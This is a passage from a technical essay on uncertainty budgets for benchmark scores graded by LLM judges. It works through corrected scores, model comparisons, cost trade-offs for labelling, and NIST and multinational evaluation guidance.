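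The distinction between Type A and Type B is separate from the one between random and systematic error. For example, a project can estimate a grader's systematic error from labelled outputs, and the uncertainty of that estimate is Type A. Type B figures aren't always less reliable. A standard deviation computed from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and an experienced person's estimate may be no worse.

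### The budget for a score of 0.60

The grader from the earlier sections has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and a J of 0.60. It accepted 66% of a new model's 2,000 outputs, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrected to 60%. The project's goal is to estimate the share of the model's answers to questions of this kind that an expert panel would accept. The project has gold labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, all from older models and none adjudicated.

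The formula needs three more inputs than before:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + (q_0 + d_0) - 1}{(q_1 + d_1) + (q_0 + d_0) - 1} + e$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_0$ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity between the older models and the new one, and e is the effect of errors in the gold labels. The best estimate of all three is zero, so they don't change the result, but they do add uncertainty. The coefficients are 1/J for the raw score p, θ/J for anything that affects sensitivity, and (1 − θ)/J for anything that affects specificity. (The coefficient for sensitivity is actually negative, but the sign disappears on squaring.)

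The Type B figures here are illustrative. Suppose the team believes each error rate could have changed by up to 5 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. That gives a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√3, or about 0.03. Suppose the team would also give two-to-one odds that a panel's labels would move the score by no more than 2 points.

| Source | Type | Standard uncertainty | Coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
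|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 2,000 outputs | A | 0.011 | 1.67 | 0.018 | 8% |
| Estimated sensitivity | A | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 23% |
| Estimated specificity | A | 0.046 | 0.67 | 0.031 | 24% |
| Shift in sensitivity on the new model | B | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 23% |
| Shift in specificity on the new model | B | 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.020 | 10% |
| Gold-label error | B | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 10% |
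| Combined | | | | 0.062 | 100% |

The first three rows combine to 0.046, the figure from the earlier correction. All six combine to 0.062, so with k = 2 the project reports 0.60 ± 0.12.

The table has no separate row for the judge's inconsistency between repeated runs. That inconsistency affects both the 2,000 verdicts and the 200 calibration verdicts, so the first three rows already include it, and JCGM warns against counting an effect twice.

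The total assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for the two shifts. If the new model writes more persuasively than the old ones, the judge will probably accept more of both its correct and its incorrect answers. Sensitivity then rises and specificity falls, and both changes make the corrected score too high. If the shifts always occurred together like this, their contributions would add up to 0.050 instead of combining to 0.036, and the interval would widen to ±0.14.

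The calculation also treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate, which works here because J is known to within about 9% of its value. For a grader with a J of 0.20 and the same number of labels, that uncertainty would be about 35%, so simulating the whole calculation would be safer.

### The cheapest entry to reduce

Suppose an expert label costs $5 and a judge's verdict 0.4 cents, the price in the essay-grading study. The project could spend its money in several ways:

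| Change | Extra cost | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 |
| Grade 8,000 more outputs | $32 | 0.060 |
| Label 200 more outputs from older models | $1,000 | 0.054 |
| Label 200 random outputs from the new model, use Rogan–Gladen | $1,000 | 0.051 |
| Label 200 random outputs from the new model, use PPI++ | $1,000 | 0.034 |

Sampling is the cheapest entry to reduce, if more benchmark questions are available. Choi and colleagues derive the least expensive mix of labels and verdicts for a given precision, which at these prices is about one label for every 46 graded outputs. The project has one for every ten, so by their formula it should buy verdicts first. But the formula covers only the first three rows of the budget, and even an unlimited number of verdicts would reduce the total only to 0.059.

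Money is best spent on labeling a random sample of the new model's outputs. These labels remove both shift entries from the uncertainty budget, and the random sampling lets the project switch to the more precise PPI++. Gold-label error's share of the variance then rises from a tenth to a third, so adjudication is the next thing to pay for.

### Entries that resist a number

A project could estimate the uncertainty from the *choice of judge* by running five judges and entering the standard deviation of their scores in the budget. Like the single-judge ceiling, this figure depends on which judges the project includes, because the five aren't a random sample from any population of judges. Anand observes that no published work states which population of judges its results are meant to cover. Calibration also changes what this entry means, since giving each judge its own correction largely removes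 differences in severity, and most of what remains is already in the shift rows.

*Prompt wording* is similar. Calibrating and grading with the same prompt accounts for that prompt's errors, but not for the effect of trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the best score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that developers can exploit such unmeasured variation to raise a score without improving the model.

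Messing also separates variance that shrinks with more data from sensitivity to the researcher's own choices, and notes that ordinary intervals become less trustworthy as the data grow. Suppose the choice of judge and prompt adds a standard uncertainty of 0.03 that the interval leaves out. With 2,000 outputs, a nominal 95% interval based on sampling alone would contain the true score 68% of the time. With 20,000 outputs, that would fall to 28%, because more outputs narrow the interval without reducing the 0.03.

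An uncertainty budget can't include an unnoticed *version shift*. The GUM states that unknown systematic effects can't be included, and that its measures of uncertainty don't cover blunders. A project can measure any shift by having the judge regrade the project's anchor set on the day of the evaluation.

*Definitional uncertainty* can sometimes be quantified. Adding the 4.3 points from the earlier example of ambiguous criteria would raise the total to 0.076 and widen the interval to ±0.15. But someone has to decide which readings of the criteria are reasonable, and people who disagree about the criteria will probably disagree about that too.

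Disagreement among experts doesn't always belong in the budget. If the project defines its score as the average share of physicians who would accept an answer, the disagreement is part of what the score measures, and only the error in estimating that share counts as uncertainty.

### Widening the interval, adding judges or narrowing the claim

A project can *widen the interval* to account for these entries. This is reasonable when the direction of the error is unknown, but it is a poor substitute for correcting a known error. The raw score of 0.66 is about 6 points too high. A team could report 0.66 with an interval wide enough to include 0.60, but the interval would be centred on a value the team has good reason to think is wrong, and JCGM advises against this except in very special circumstances.

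*Reporting scores under several judges* shows readers how much the score varies between judges, without assuming that the judges represent some larger population. It is most informative when each judge has its own correction. Suppose three judges give corrected scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.63, each with a standard uncertainty of about 0.05. Those differences are no larger than calibration noise. Scores of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 would be much too far apart to be explained by calibration noise, so at least one of the corrections must have failed on the new model. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the corrections worked than it may seem, because the judges may share errors and usually rely on the same gold labels.

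*Narrowing the claim* reduces the uncertainty by, in effect, changing what one claims to measure. The GUM gives an example from electrical measurement. When a laboratory calibrates a high-quality voltage standard, the relative uncertainty is 4 × 10⁻⁷ if it states the result in volts, but 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one-twentieth as much, if it states the result in terms of an agreed value of a physical constant.

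For the benchmark, the narrow claim is "this judge, with this prompt, accepts 66% of the model's answers". Its standard uncertainty is 0.011, less than a fifth of 0.062. A developer who checks each week whether a chatbot has become worse may need nothing more, as long as the judge stays the same. But the 66% does not measure how many answers are correct, and anyone who repeats it without mentioning the judge and prompt makes the broad claim with far too narrow an interval. A company that advertises its model's accuracy should give the corrected score and the wider interval.

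### The difference between two models

Suppose the same grader accepts 72% of a second new model's answers to the same 2,000 questions. Its corrected score is 0.70, so it leads by 0.10. The formula for the lead is simpler than the one for a score:

$$\hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A = \frac{p_B - p_A}{J}$$

The false acceptances that the correction subtracts from each score cancel out, so an error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity now matters only through J, with a coefficient of 0.10/0.60, or 0.17. JCGM recommends writing out the shared inputs in this way when handling two results from the same instrument.

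| Source | Score of 0.60 | Lead of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of outputs | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Estimated specificity | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Shifts on the new models | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gold-label error | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Combined | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The sampling entry assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the verdicts on the two models' answers, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If the models answered different questions, the sampling entry would be 0.024. The gold-label entry assumes that half of the variance is common to both models. If the annotators were equally lenient with both, this entry would be zero.

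The shifts don't cancel, because each model may affect the judge differently, and their total effect is larger than in the single score because there are now two models. The lead is 0.10 ± 0.12, so the project can't say which model is better. If both models shifted the judge's error rates by the same amount, as two versions of one model might, the combined uncertainty would be 0.029 and the lead 0.10 ± 0.06. Whether the lead is convincing depends almost entirely on this assumption, so a team comparing very different models should label outputs from both.

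Shared errors add up in a sum. The GUM describes ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm. Similarly, when a team averages ten benchmarks corrected with the same error rates, the calibration error doesn't average out.

### Tools and guidance

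Miller's 2024 paper on the statistics of model evaluations is the usual starting point. According to Anand, it argues for reporting uncertainty and gives formulas for the uncertainty that comes from sampling questions, but leaves open what happens when a judge does the scoring. It covers the first row of the budget.

Keller and colleagues' report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, recommends *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, described in NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They can also show where the variation comes from. On two sets of reasoning problems, the language models averaged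 about 83%. On one set, their results varied more from question to question, so more questions would help there. On the other, they were less consistent when they answered the same question again, so repeated runs are more useful. The summary doesn't cover judge error, so a project that uses a judge has to add rows for it to the uncertainty budget.

In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a more general draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance by ten governments from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and gives more specific advice about judges. It says evaluators should validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, and may use several judges and prediction-powered inference. They should also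 report standard errors or intervals, and keep the judge's logs along with the model version, provider and prompts. This advice is sound, and the logs would let someone else rebuild an uncertainty budget later. However, the document doesn't explain how to combine the uncertainties, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

The most convenient tool for the calculations is probably evalstats, the free software released with *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Given a spreadsheet of scores with human labels for some items, it selects a suitable method and corrects every estimate for the judge's bias. It reports intervals for the differences between systems and groups systems that are statistically tied. One example in the paper compares three models on 80 items each with only 25 human labels. The intervals are Type A because they are calculated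 from the available data. They don't include errors in the human labels or the effect of a later change of judge, so the user still has to add those.

According to JCGM, a good report lets someone update the result when new information arrives. For the worked example, that means publishing the definition of the score, the table with the basis for each entry, the combined uncertainty of 0.062 and the coverage factor k = 2. JCGM also avoids the term "confidence interval" when some entries are Type B, because the 95% level then depends partly on judgment.

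### Is the precision false?

Three unmeasured values account for 44% of the variance in the worked budget. A critic could say that reporting a combined standard uncertainty of 0.062 makes guesses look scientific, and that a team that wants a significant result can guess lower. Halving all three values would give an interval of ±0.10, and doubling them would give ±0.19.

The usual reply is that leaving out an entry is also a guess, because it assumes the entry is zero. For a grader that nobody has tested on the new model, zero is the least plausible value. The table also lets a critic dispute one number at a time and recalculate the total. The GUM recommends at most two significant figures for an uncertainty, and it doesn't claim that the procedure can replace "critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

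This reply works for a published table, but not for a bare "± 0.12", and it doesn't help if a guess is wrong by a large factor. In Fiedler's biology example, the judge's sensitivity differed by 24 points between two models of similar ability, eight times the 0.03 in the budget. A shift that large would move the corrected score by the same amount, twice the half-width of the reported interval. JCGM advises collecting more data when an entry based only on assumed limits contributes significantly to the total, and the shift in sensitivity is such an entry. Until the project has labels for the new model, it would do better to report the judge's raw acceptance rate under the narrow claim than to attach an interval to the corrected score.
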